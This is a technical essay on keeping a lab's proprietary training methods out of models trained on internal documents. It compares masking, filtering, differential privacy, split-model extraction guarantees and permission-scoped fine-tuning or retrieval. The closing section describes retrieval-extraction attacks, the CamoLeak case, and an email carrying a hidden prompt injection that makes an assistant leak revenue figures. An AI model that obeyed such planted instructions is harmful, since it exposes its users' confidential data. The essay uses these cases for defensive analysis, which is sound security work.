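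Masking personal details in the training data reduced the share an attacker could recover by querying the model from 23% to 0%. An attacker who had the masked text and 100 candidates for a missing detail chose correctly 70% of the time when the model was trained without masking. Masking reduced this to 1%, which is no better than guessing.

The count of zero leaks is too optimistic, because the same software masked the training data and checked the output. If it missed a name in the training data, it would probably miss that name in the output too. Lukas and colleagues cite a tagger for medical records that found 97% of names but only 80% of the numbers identifying care units, and they conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leaks.

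They also tested whether an attacker could tell which sentences the model had trained on. Their score is the chance that the attack ranks a training sentence above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Masking lowered the score only from 0.96 to 0.82, because the model had still learned the rest of each sentence.

Masking names in a lab's documents often leaves the secret in the rest of the sentence. A scrubbed design document might read "[MASK] moves to harder data when scores on the held-out problems stop improving", which hides the recipe's code name but discloses the idea. Lukas and colleagues make a similar point about people, noting that no publicly available tagger recognises a description of somebody's appearance, because that requires understanding the language.

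A tagger can find every number in a corpus, but a coding model trained on files with all the numbers masked wouldn't be very useful, so someone has to decide which numbers to mask.

Rewriting could in principle keep a document's lesson about debugging and remove the method being debugged. Bhatt and colleagues are generally sceptical of cleaning company data, arguing that scrubbing and removing duplicates offer no formal guarantee and often can't be applied to structured business information.

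### Removing the most exposed documents

A lab could choose which documents to delete by risk instead of by subject. It would train a model, find the documents that an attacker could most easily tell were in the training data, remove them and train again. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on 50,000 labelled images and found that it worked much less well than expected.

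Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small image classifiers on random halves of a dataset and measured how reliably an attack could tell whether each image had been in a model's training set. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images. Nearly all of these were among the 5,000 most exposed images. The attack identified only 0.1% of the other 45,000, so removing the exposed images should have cut the risk fifteenfold. When the researchers removed them and retrained, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images, which cut the risk by a factor of only about 2.5.

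The removal exposed images that had been safe. This is probably because an unusual image is less conspicuous when the data contains others like it, and removing those makes it stand out. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect. For the ten images whose exposure rose most, excluding those with duplicates, removing just 25 well-chosen images caused over half of the increase.

These were image classifiers, and the attack only detected whether an image was in the training data. If language models behave the same way, deleting the recipe's 40 documents would still protect the recipe, but it could make a related project's documents easier to detect. An audit from before a clean-up therefore doesn't apply to the model trained after it, and the lab has to run the audit again.

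### Withholding a whole subject

The best evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that would lack knowledge related to such weapons, even after its weights became public. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then removed every pretraining document that contained two or more of those terms, 8.42% of the total. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

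On a test where the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those that other models could answer without reading the question.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been withheld, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but they caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

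This part of the evidence is more favourable to a lab protecting its secrets than to the original purpose of keeping biological knowledge out of models. An attacker who wants biological knowledge can collect papers and fine-tune the model on them, but a thief who wants the lab's recipe can't, because any text that would teach it to the model would already contain the secret. The thief can fine-tune a stolen model on related public material, hoping to bring out knowledge that it holds but doesn't show. O'Brien and colleagues' models still lacked the biological knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which suggests there was little to bring out.

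Filtering has since become more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep related biology. They used a classifier to flag individual tokens instead of deleting whole documents. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't penalized for failing to predict them. A second version also replaces them with a placeholder.

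Filtering individual tokens matters because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2 was trained on English pages that contained occasional French sentences, and it picked up basic French. Rathi and Radford's largest model, trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the factor was about 30. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology than document filtering did.

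In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which would help labs if it held at their scale. But the largest model tested was very small by current standards, and the paper leaves open whether the finding applies even to other scientific models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than withholding text, mixing ordinary pretraining with steps that adjust the weights in the opposite direction to make the model worse at medicine. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. For the reason above, this extra resistance helps a lab less than the filtering itself.

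A lab may not be able to separate the recipe from the rest of its documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents", and the recipe fits that description well. But biology's dangerous topics have their own vocabulary, so a list of two-word phrases found enough of the material, whereas the recipe uses words like "stage", "held-out" and "batch", which occur all over a lab's files. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) raises this problem even for hazardous science, where dangerous and harmless knowledge share words and concepts. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that keyword filters can remove particular facts more easily, while removing an abstract concept takes a filter based on a language model. A lab would need a language-model filter trained on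 examples of each method it wants to hide.

### Cleaning the recipe out of the corpus

If the lab deletes the design document that sets out the staged-training recipe, the other 39 documents are still in the corpus, including the configuration file, the code that reads it and the comments in which researchers argue about it.

The file is the easiest part to handle. A secret scanner won't flag it because it contains no credentials, but anyone who knows its three unusual settings can search for them and mask every copy. The other nine lines are of little use without those settings.

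The code is a bigger problem, because it carries out the rule step by step. A competent engineer could work out the rule by reading it, and so could a model. If the lab deletes the code as well, the model can't help anyone maintain the training system. The lab could mask only the lines that reveal the rule, using a method like Rathi and Radford's, but someone would have to identify those lines and do it again whenever the code changes.

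A classifier is most useful on comments and messages, because that is where people explain what they are doing. It will still let through remarks such as "it stalled again, so we moved on early", which mean little alone. Enough of them, combined with the experiment logs, might let a model infer the rule behind them.

A filter for sensitive material is likely to remove the post-mortems on a failed method but keep the routine plans written before the large runs. The model would then learn only the case for the abandoned method, so a partial clean-up could leave the lab with a worse research assistant than no clean-up.

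All of this assumes that the person searching the documents knows the recipe. But a large lab may have hundreds of such methods, with different people cleared to know each one, including some that nobody has yet recognised as valuable.

### What the model loses

The documents a lab most wants to protect are often the ones that would make an internal research model useful. A model trained on the lab's training recipe, and on documents explaining why fixed switching points failed, can help plan the next large training run. If the lab removes this material, the model will give much the same advice as a public one.

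The main reply is that much of the work these models do doesn't involve secrets. Google, for example, has models that repair broken builds and answer reviewers' comments. Bhatt and colleagues say companies fine-tune on private data for tasks such as completing code from internal repositories and writing documents that follow a company template. An engineer who wants to know why a job crashed on the cluster needs a model that understands the cluster, but the model doesn't need to know secrets such as the order of the training data.

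This reply is strong for software engineering but weaker for research. Someone deciding which experiment to run next wants to know what the lab has already tried, including what failed, and a rival would pay for that record.

A lab could train two models, a general one on the cleaned corpus and a second one on the full corpus for the few people cleared to see it. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a way to get something similar from a single training run. The developer steers restricted knowledge into a chosen part of the weights, then deletes that part to make the general version. Unlike filtering, this partly makes up for the classifier's mistakes, because related text that it failed to flag tends to affect the same part of the weights. The paper reports that such methods have kept working when only half of the harmful examples were labeled. The full version still contains the secrets, so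 the lab has to guard it as closely as the documents.

The best option depends on how much of the model's usefulness comes from the restricted documents. A lab could measure this by training one model with them and one without, then having its researchers use both for a month without knowing which is which. No public account of an internal model includes such a comparison.

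## Differential privacy and what it protects

Unlike cleaning a corpus, differential privacy doesn't depend on somebody recognising the secrets. It changes the training procedure so that no single piece of data can have much influence on the finished model. A mathematical proof puts an upper bound on that influence, and the bound holds whatever attack someone later tries.

### The definition

Imagine training a model on the whole internal corpus, and then again with one document missing. Training involves random choices, so each procedure could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be nearly as likely with the document as without it. In the form given by Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two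 datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the document has no effect. At ε = 2, including the document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4.

Suppose one document contains a random nine-digit code. A model that never saw the document would produce the code once in a billion tries. Ignoring δ, a model trained on it with ε = 2 would produce the code at most 7.4 times in a billion. The guarantee is much weaker for anything a model could easily guess. If a model trained without the document suggests an idea in it in 10% of replies, a model trained with the document could suggest that idea in as many as 74%.

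The limit also covers anything people later compute from the model, so it still holds if someone steals the weights or distills the private model into a public one.

### How the training works

The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step of ordinary training, an algorithm computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers describing how the penalty changes as each weight changes, and uses it to adjust the weights. DP-SGD does this as follows:

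1. Draw a random batch of examples, giving every example in the dataset the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g* for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing it with *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*), where ‖*g*‖ is its length and *C* is a chosen maximum. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
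5. Adjust the weights using the result.
6. Keep an account of the privacy lost at each step, and convert the total into ε and δ.

Clipping keeps an unusual document from changing the weights more than any other document can, and the noise hides the influence that remains. In practice, developers choose ε and δ first and then calculate how much noise they need.

Large batches reduce the effect of the added noise, because the signal grows with the number of examples while the noise in the total stays the same size. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, gives an average batch of about 518,000 sequences for each of 100,000 updates, on 2,048 chips. The model's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), advises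 developers to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than they would without differential privacy.

### The privacy unit and the price

Interpreting a differential privacy guarantee requires knowing what the developer counts as one unit. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The pipeline split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. A 5,000-token design document would therefore be about five units even if the corpus held only one copy.

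VaultGemma scored well below Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size, which trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

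Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training data. The largest relative loss in the table is in recalling facts, which matters to a lab that wants a model to recall its past results.

### From one document to forty

The staged-training recipe is spread over 40 documents, so protecting it means limiting the effect of all 40 together. A standard result called group privacy says how a guarantee weakens. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one document, it is

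(*k*ε, *k* · e^((*k*−1)ε) · δ)-private

for any group of *k* documents. The reasoning is simple: remove the documents one at a time, and each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so *k* removals can change it by e^(*k*ε). *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives a slightly tighter second term, δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 2 per document, differential privacy guarantees that including one document raises the probability of any output by a factor of at most 7.4. For 40 documents together, the maximum is e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit that high has almost no practical effect.

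The protection runs out long before 40. Suppose the file's three unusual settings have 125,000 possible combinations, and a model without the documents would guess among them evenly. The guarantee then sets these limits on the chance of producing the true combination in one try, leaving out δ, which is negligible for the small groups at VaultGemma's setting:

| Documents containing the settings | Largest factor | Highest permitted chance |
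|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 18% |
| 6 | 162,755 | No limit |
| 40 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | No limit |

This formula is pessimistic. Chua and colleagues note that tighter group bounds exist for DP-SGD, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) argues that ε and δ are too crude a measure for groups. It instead measures privacy by how hard it is to tell two overlapping distributions apart. If VaultGemma's training behaved like a single addition of Gaussian noise, its guarantee for one sequence would roughly correspond to two bell curves whose centres are a third of a standard deviation apart, which are very hard to distinguish. For forty sequences, the centres would be about 13 standard deviations apart, and the curves would be easy to distinguish. This method avoids the absurd number, but the recipe still gets no useful protection.

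### Shared methods and stray passwords

Differential privacy hides what is specific to one record while allowing a model to learn what many records share. A lab's important techniques appear in many of its records, because people use them, argue about them and debug them. Document-level privacy should therefore protect a password that appears in one document better than it protects a technique.

Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma has essentially not learned it, but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. This works well for a model trained on public web pages, because widely repeated facts are mostly public already. But a lab's method can be common knowledge to hundreds of employees and unknown to everyone else, so this protection may not cover it.

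However, a model may fail to learn shared information even when the guarantee allows it to. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared up to 900 times (60 times in each of 15 passes over the data), but at ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of them. Noise can therefore keep a model from learning information that the group formula doesn't protect.

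Large models trained with differential privacy seem to retain some repeated text. The VaultGemma team tested about a million passages sampled evenly across the training data and detected no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that most of those passages probably occurred only once. They tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy but has about twice as many weights. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

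Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that VaultGemma was trained on the Pile, and a passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times across the web. But their result fits the central argument better than the GPT-2 experiment does. The two results probably differ because VaultGemma's enormous batches kept the noise small relative to what many sequences had in common. A lab fine-tuning on a modest corpus can't easily do the same.

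Some techniques are not widely shared. A new idea may exist only in one researcher's notes, and a failed alternative to the recipe appears in only a few documents. Document-level privacy gives these some protection. But more documents describe a method as it succeeds, so the protection weakens as the method becomes worth stealing. A stray password gets the strongest protection, but it is also the easiest secret to deal with in another way, because the lab can cancel it.

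### Making a whole team the unit

A lab could apply the guarantee to a larger unit, such as everything one person or team has written. If all 40 documents came from one team, removing that team's output would remove the recipe, and the group problem would disappear.

Chua and colleagues tested per-person differential privacy on the Enron emails. The average sender had 13 emails in the training data and one had 5,049, so a guarantee for each email would have protected some people far less than others. They compared two methods. One caps the number of emails per person and adds enough noise to protect all of a person's emails together. The other averages each person's gradients and clips the average, so that the person counts as one example.

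Adding privacy made the small GPT-2 model they used much worse at predicting text. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next one as hard to predict, so lower is better. With at most ten emails per person, the first method gave a perplexity of 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1, compared with 19.5 without privacy. On summaries of books, where each book was the unit, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 without privacy to 27.0 at ε = 8.

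Those emails came from about 18,000 senders, but a lab might have 50 research teams. Even with the same noise setting, averaging over at most 50 teams, instead of VaultGemma's 518,000 units, would make the noise about 10,000 times larger relative to the average gradient, so the model might learn very little.

Teams also share methods, so the recipe's settings will appear in several teams' documents, and the lab again has to count how many units contain the secret. A team-sized unit does have one advantage for a general assistant, which could still learn what most teams share. That is likely to include build tools and naming conventions, but it will also include the lab's standard way of training models.

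### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

A more practical approach is to pretrain a model on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on the sensitive data. The model has already learned language, so the privacy limit applies only to what it learns from the private corpus. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls, 2020) reported that this made private language modelling possible where it had not been before. Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues published further work in 2021, and private fine-tuning has since become the usual way to adapt a public model to sensitive text.

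The VaultGemma team criticise applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because this leaves the pretraining data unprotected. That matters little to a lab whose pretraining data is public and whose secrets are all in the fine-tuning corpus, but it would matter if the pretraining data included old internal code.

The main drawback of differential privacy for a lab is that the model learns fewer facts from the lab's documents. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter public model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly didn't exist when it was pretrained. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked each claim. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model gained nothing at the stricter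 setting. It still made confident claims, and more of them were false than after ordinary fine-tuning. A research assistant with the same problem would invent experimental results.

Results on code look better. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on 25 recent Python repositories, treating each snippet as a unit. At ε = 10, memorization fell by about 70% for software licences, the text the models repeated most often, but by only about 20% for control flow, such as loops and if-statements. The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 general programming problems, didn't fall significantly at ε of 10, 1 or even 0.1. But a model can solve those problems without having learned anything from the 25 repositories, so the scores don't show how much internal knowledge a model can still learn under the privacy limit. A separate test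 on problems drawn from the repositories also found no significant loss, but it had only 45 problems.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *PrivCode*, found a larger loss in performance and a way to recover part of it. They fine-tuned a small code model privately and used it to generate artificial training examples. They discarded code that failed to run or didn't match its instructions, then trained a larger model on the rest without adding noise. The larger model is exposed to the private code only through the small one, so the same privacy guarantee applies to it. At ε = 4, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems after this process, compared with 59.8% after direct private fine-tuning and 80.5% with no privacy.

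Liu and colleagues also planted five kinds of personal detail, such as an email address and a password, in the training data 100 times each. Averaged across four models, those trained without differential privacy reproduced 75% of these kinds in the code they wrote, and those trained at ε = 4 reproduced none. The group formula gives no meaningful guarantee for 100 repetitions at that setting, so this is more evidence that noise can protect data better than the proof guarantees. However, the researchers used ordinary programming prompts, and a determined attacker might have recovered something.

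Their guarantee would also suit a lab badly because it covers the code but treats the accompanying instruction as public. An engineer's request for "a scheduler that moves to harder data when held-out scores stall" contains the recipe's main idea. Liu and colleagues also argue that links within code matter less because snippets are short and the limit covers a whole snippet. That argument doesn't apply to the recipe, because its links run between documents.

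### Guarantees against extraction

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) presents a method that limits what a model's answers can reveal, rather than what the model learns from each document. The method splits the fine-tuning data in half and trains a separate model on each half. When a user asks a question, the system compares the two models' scores for every possible next token and uses the lower one. If one model has memorized a password and the other wasn't trained on it, the second model's low score keeps the password out of the answer.

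Two refinements make the guarantee much stronger. The system divides each probability by the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities, so that one memorized token doesn't distort the scores of all the others. It also keeps each fine-tuned model's scores only for the ten tokens where fine-tuning mattered most, and uses the scores from before fine-tuning for the rest.

Segal and colleagues prove that the combined model's relative score for any token is at most e^*k* times the score from either adjusted half. For 99% of the prompts they measured, *k* was no more than 0.004, so the combined score could exceed either half's by about 0.4% at most. Without the second refinement, the figure was 0.98, which allows the combined score to be up to about 2.7 times either half's. The figure for an older method that works on raw probabilities was 11.6, though on a different scale. Deriving a limit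 on extraction from this bound requires further assumptions, including that the models' typical probabilities stay close together.

In the experiments, the attacker could see token probabilities. The attacker extracted a person's complete 10-digit ID number from one unprotected, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in 73% of attempts, and from the combined model in under 0.1%. The average exposure of three-word canaries planted in the training data fell from 28 bits to 1.4, the same as for text the model hadn't trained on. When the attacker supplied the start of a mathematics abstract from the training data and guessed the next token, accuracy fell from 84% to 46%, compared with 38% for unseen abstracts. The combined model predicted new text at least as well as the unprotected one.

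The proof requires that at least one of the two models never trained on the secret or anything equivalent in meaning. If the lab split its corpus at random, the chance of all 40 recipe documents landing in the same half would be about two in a trillion. Both models would then probably learn the recipe to some degree, so the lower of their two scores would still be high. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar documents in the same half, but the lab would first have to find them, just as it would to delete them. Unlike deletion, keeping them in one half would leave the lab with a model that has learned the recipe, for use by people with clearance.

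The method also takes more computing time, since the system runs three models for every token. Two of them each train on only half of the data. The method does not protect against theft of the weights, because a thief can directly query the model trained on the secret.

### Is differential privacy workable for a company's data?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that differential privacy is not an adequate safeguard for sensitive company information. Even a private training procedure allows some leakage, they say, and keeping the model useful often requires a large ε, which weakens the guarantee. They add that this information spans groups of related records, so a company would need group privacy, and the extra noise would make the model too poor to deploy. They propose instead giving a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read everything in its training data.

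The group formula supports their point about related records, and the drop in correct claims after private fine-tuning supports their point about usefulness. But they report no experiment in which a company fine-tuned a model with group privacy and found it useless. At Catal and colleagues' strictest setting, ε = 0.1 per snippet, a group of 40 would have a factor of e⁴, or about 55, instead of e⁸⁰. That is a meaningful limit, but the chance of it failing could be several percent or more, because δ grows about 500-fold for such a group and Catal and colleagues set δ to one over the number of training samples, probably a few thousand. General programming ability still survived at that setting.

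A lab could therefore compromise by adding enough noise to protect any group of 40 documents while still letting the model learn patterns that occur in 40,000, such as how the company's code is organised. But a model that has provably absorbed almost nothing from the 40 recipe documents can't advise researchers on the recipe. Differential privacy applies to every user alike, so a cleared researcher would get the same uninformative answer as a rival. The compromise also wouldn't protect a method so central to the lab that it appears in thousands of experiment logs.

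## Giving a model internal knowledge by retrieval or by training

Suppose Ana works on a lab's staged-training recipe and Chen isn't cleared for it. The lab wants its system to give Ana good advice about the recipe and to give Chen none. Differential privacy can't treat the two of them differently. Retrieval can, question by question, but training can do so only if the lab decides beforehand who may use which weights.

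### How the two routes work

A retrieval system cuts the lab's documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. When Ana asks how to schedule the data for her next training run, the system computes an embedding of her question. It also checks each document's access control list, which records who may read it. From the passages Ana may read, it picks the few whose embeddings are closest to her question's and puts them in the model's input. The model then answers using the recipe in those passages.

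The system should check permissions before it ranks the passages. If it picked the five best matches from the whole store and then removed the forbidden ones, Chen might get nothing, even though a sixth passage that he is allowed to read would have helped him. He could also infer from an empty result that the lab has a restricted project on the subject.

Training merges the documents into weights that all users share. If the lab withdraws a user's access to a document, a retrieval system stops drawing on it from that user's next question. A trained model can go on revealing the document's contents to that user until the lab blocks their access to the model or trains a new one without it.

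### Who may use a fine-tuned model

In place of differential privacy, Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. This rule doesn't depend on how much the model memorizes, because even if it reproduced all of those documents, its users would learn nothing they couldn't have looked up.

The rule assumes that fine-tuning starts from a model trained on public data. A lab that starts from a model it has already trained on internal code has to apply the rule to that code too.

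It is hard to choose which people should share a model and which documents it should train on. A separate model for each employee would cost too much. A single model for the whole company could train only on documents that everyone may read, which would leave out most of what makes it useful. Bhatt and colleagues look for groupings between these extremes. They represent the permissions as a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each person to each document that person may read. A biclique is a group of people and a group of documents in which every person has a line to every document. A model trained on the documents in a biclique and used only by the people in it satisfies the rule.

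In an example with two documents and three people, Ana and Ben may read both the recipe and the style guide, but Chen may read only the style guide. Ana and Ben form a biclique with both documents, which has four lines. All three people form another biclique with the style guide, which has three lines.

Finding the biclique with the most lines is easy here, but no known method stays fast on every large graph. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

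1. Take each distinct access list in turn. Here there are two, {Ana, Ben} and {Ana, Ben, Chen}.
2. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read. For Ana and Ben that means both documents, and for all three people it means the style guide.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of the collected documents. Here there is nobody to add.
4. Discard any result with too few people or documents, and keep the one with the most lines.

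This determines which model Ana and Ben get. The shortcut works best where a few access lists cover most documents, which Bhatt and colleagues say is common in companies.

Counting lines ignores how useful the documents are. Suppose the recipe is 40 documents and all three people may read another *n* documents. Ana and Ben's biclique then has 2 × (40 + *n*) lines, and the three-person one has 3*n*. These are equal at *n* = 80, so with 81 open documents the method picks the three-person biclique and leaves out the recipe, even though the recipe is as useful as before. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important people or documents extra weight as a later refinement. A lab could also build both models, since the rule doesn't limit it to one.

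If a lab administrator already knows who the model is for, they can name the group without a search, and the system collects every document whose access list includes everyone in the group.

Microsoft sells a product built on this method, Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. The whole team works for Microsoft, so they have an interest in the rule being practical. They report no measurements of how useful the resulting models are. This doesn't weaken the security argument, but a lab would need those measurements to decide whether fine-tuning is worthwhile.

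### Quality and cost

In an early comparison, retrieval worked much better than further training. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three models of 7 billion parameters on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training data ended. The models either retrieved passages from Wikipedia articles about the events or were trained further on those articles. One version of the training added ten paraphrases of each passage.

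| Model | Untouched | With retrieval | Trained on the articles | Trained with paraphrases | Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |

Adding paraphrases to the training data helped, which fits the later finding by Slocum and colleagues that varied documents teach a fact better than repetitive ones. Llama 2 did worse after training without paraphrases than it had before training, and each model did best with retrieval alone.

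The test suited retrieval, though. GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the articles the retrieval system searched, so one passage always contained the answer. By contrast, answering a question about why the lab stopped using fixed schedules might require information from a design document, two post-mortems and a chart.

Later results are mixed. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes one earlier study in which retrieval beat fine-tuning on plain text. It also describes studies in which fine-tuning on questions and answers brought significant gains, including one that found fine-tuning and retrieval worked well together. But a study using recent news found that models learned little from questions and answers.

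*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that most comparisons have used either open-ended writing or questions that need only one fact. It compares fine-tuning with retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), on questions that need several facts. It also warns that fine-tuning on questions and answers may teach a model the format of the answers as well as, or instead of, their content. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show how much of the lab's knowledge has moved into the weights, which a lab that cares about secrecy needs to know as much as the score.

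In most of these experiments, the model retrieves once and then answers. An agent can instead open a file, follow a reference to another, search again with better words and run a program over the results. Current models can also take in much more text than earlier ones. If the recipe's 40 documents average 2,000 tokens each, they total 80,000 tokens, which is nearly three times what Google's Goose could accept in 2024 but well within the limits of many current models. I expect both changes to help retrieval when answers are scattered across documents, but neither comparison above tests an agent searching a company's repositories against a model fine-tuned on them.

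 Ovadia and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate what retrieval can do now.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for companies whose models have to answer questions about documents outside their training data. It adds that a model will faithfully quote the wrong passage if the search returns it.

Fine-tuning costs money up front, while retrieval makes each question cost more because the model has to read extra text. If an assistant reads 20,000 tokens of documents per question and employees ask 100,000 questions a month, the extra 2 billion tokens would cost $6,000 a month at an assumed price of $3 per million. That is small compared with the model output OpenAI's median researcher was using, which cost more than $600 a day. Retrieval is also cheaper to keep current, because replacing a document changes the next answer,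 whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training.

### What a search can't fetch

Retrieval supplies text that a person or an agent has searched for. Much of an experienced researcher's judgement, such as a sense of which small-scale results usually hold up in large runs, isn't written in any passage. It comes from thousands of examples that each show little alone. Three thousand experiment logs of 2,000 tokens each total 6 million tokens, and a search that returns the five best matches would miss the pattern. Google trained its models for repairing builds and answering reviewers' comments on records of this kind.

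*The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025) compares fine-tuning to a student absorbing knowledge over time and recommends it when a model must reproduce particular structures, styles or formats. Bhatt and colleagues go further, arguing that retrieval should support fine-tuned models rather than replace them.

If an engineer asks for a script that changes the data at three fixed points, as the failed version of the recipe did, nothing in the request prompts a model that relies on retrieval to look for reasons not to write it. A model trained on the post-mortems might object without being asked. The lab can narrow this gap by telling its agents to search for past failures before they write anything, or by having them compute statistics over all 3,000 logs, but someone has to think of giving those instructions.

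A lab could then train the model on material that everyone may read, to teach it habits and conventions, and have it retrieve the restricted documents. This works well for software engineering but less well for research, where a habit of judgement, such as distrust of fixed schedules, can also be one of the lab's secrets.

### How retrieval systems leak

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, attacked chat systems that retrieved text from a store of 500,000 Enron emails and a store of 200,000 medical dialogues. One part of each prompt steered the search, and another told the model to repeat the text it had received. With random web text steering the search, 116 of 250 prompts made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens verbatim from the emails. When the prompts named particular diseases, 183 of 250 made it copy from the medical dialogues. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the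 Beans* (2024) reports a 100% success rate for its attack on customized versions of ChatGPT.

In Zeng and colleagues' systems, the attacker could search the whole document store. If a system retrieves only documents the user is allowed to read, getting it to repeat them all reveals nothing the user couldn't already see. The results are a reason to restrict what the system retrieves rather than rely on the model to withhold restricted documents.

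Zeng and colleagues also found that adding retrieved text made models much less likely to repeat their own training data. A lab shouldn't count on this to protect a model trained on secrets, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without retrieval.

Checking who is asking isn't enough when someone else can influence the assistant. The CamoLeak attack made GitHub's Copilot Chat send out the contents of repositories it was allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar attack by email. Bob writes to Alice to suggest a meeting and hides in the message an instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice approves the reply because it looks harmless.

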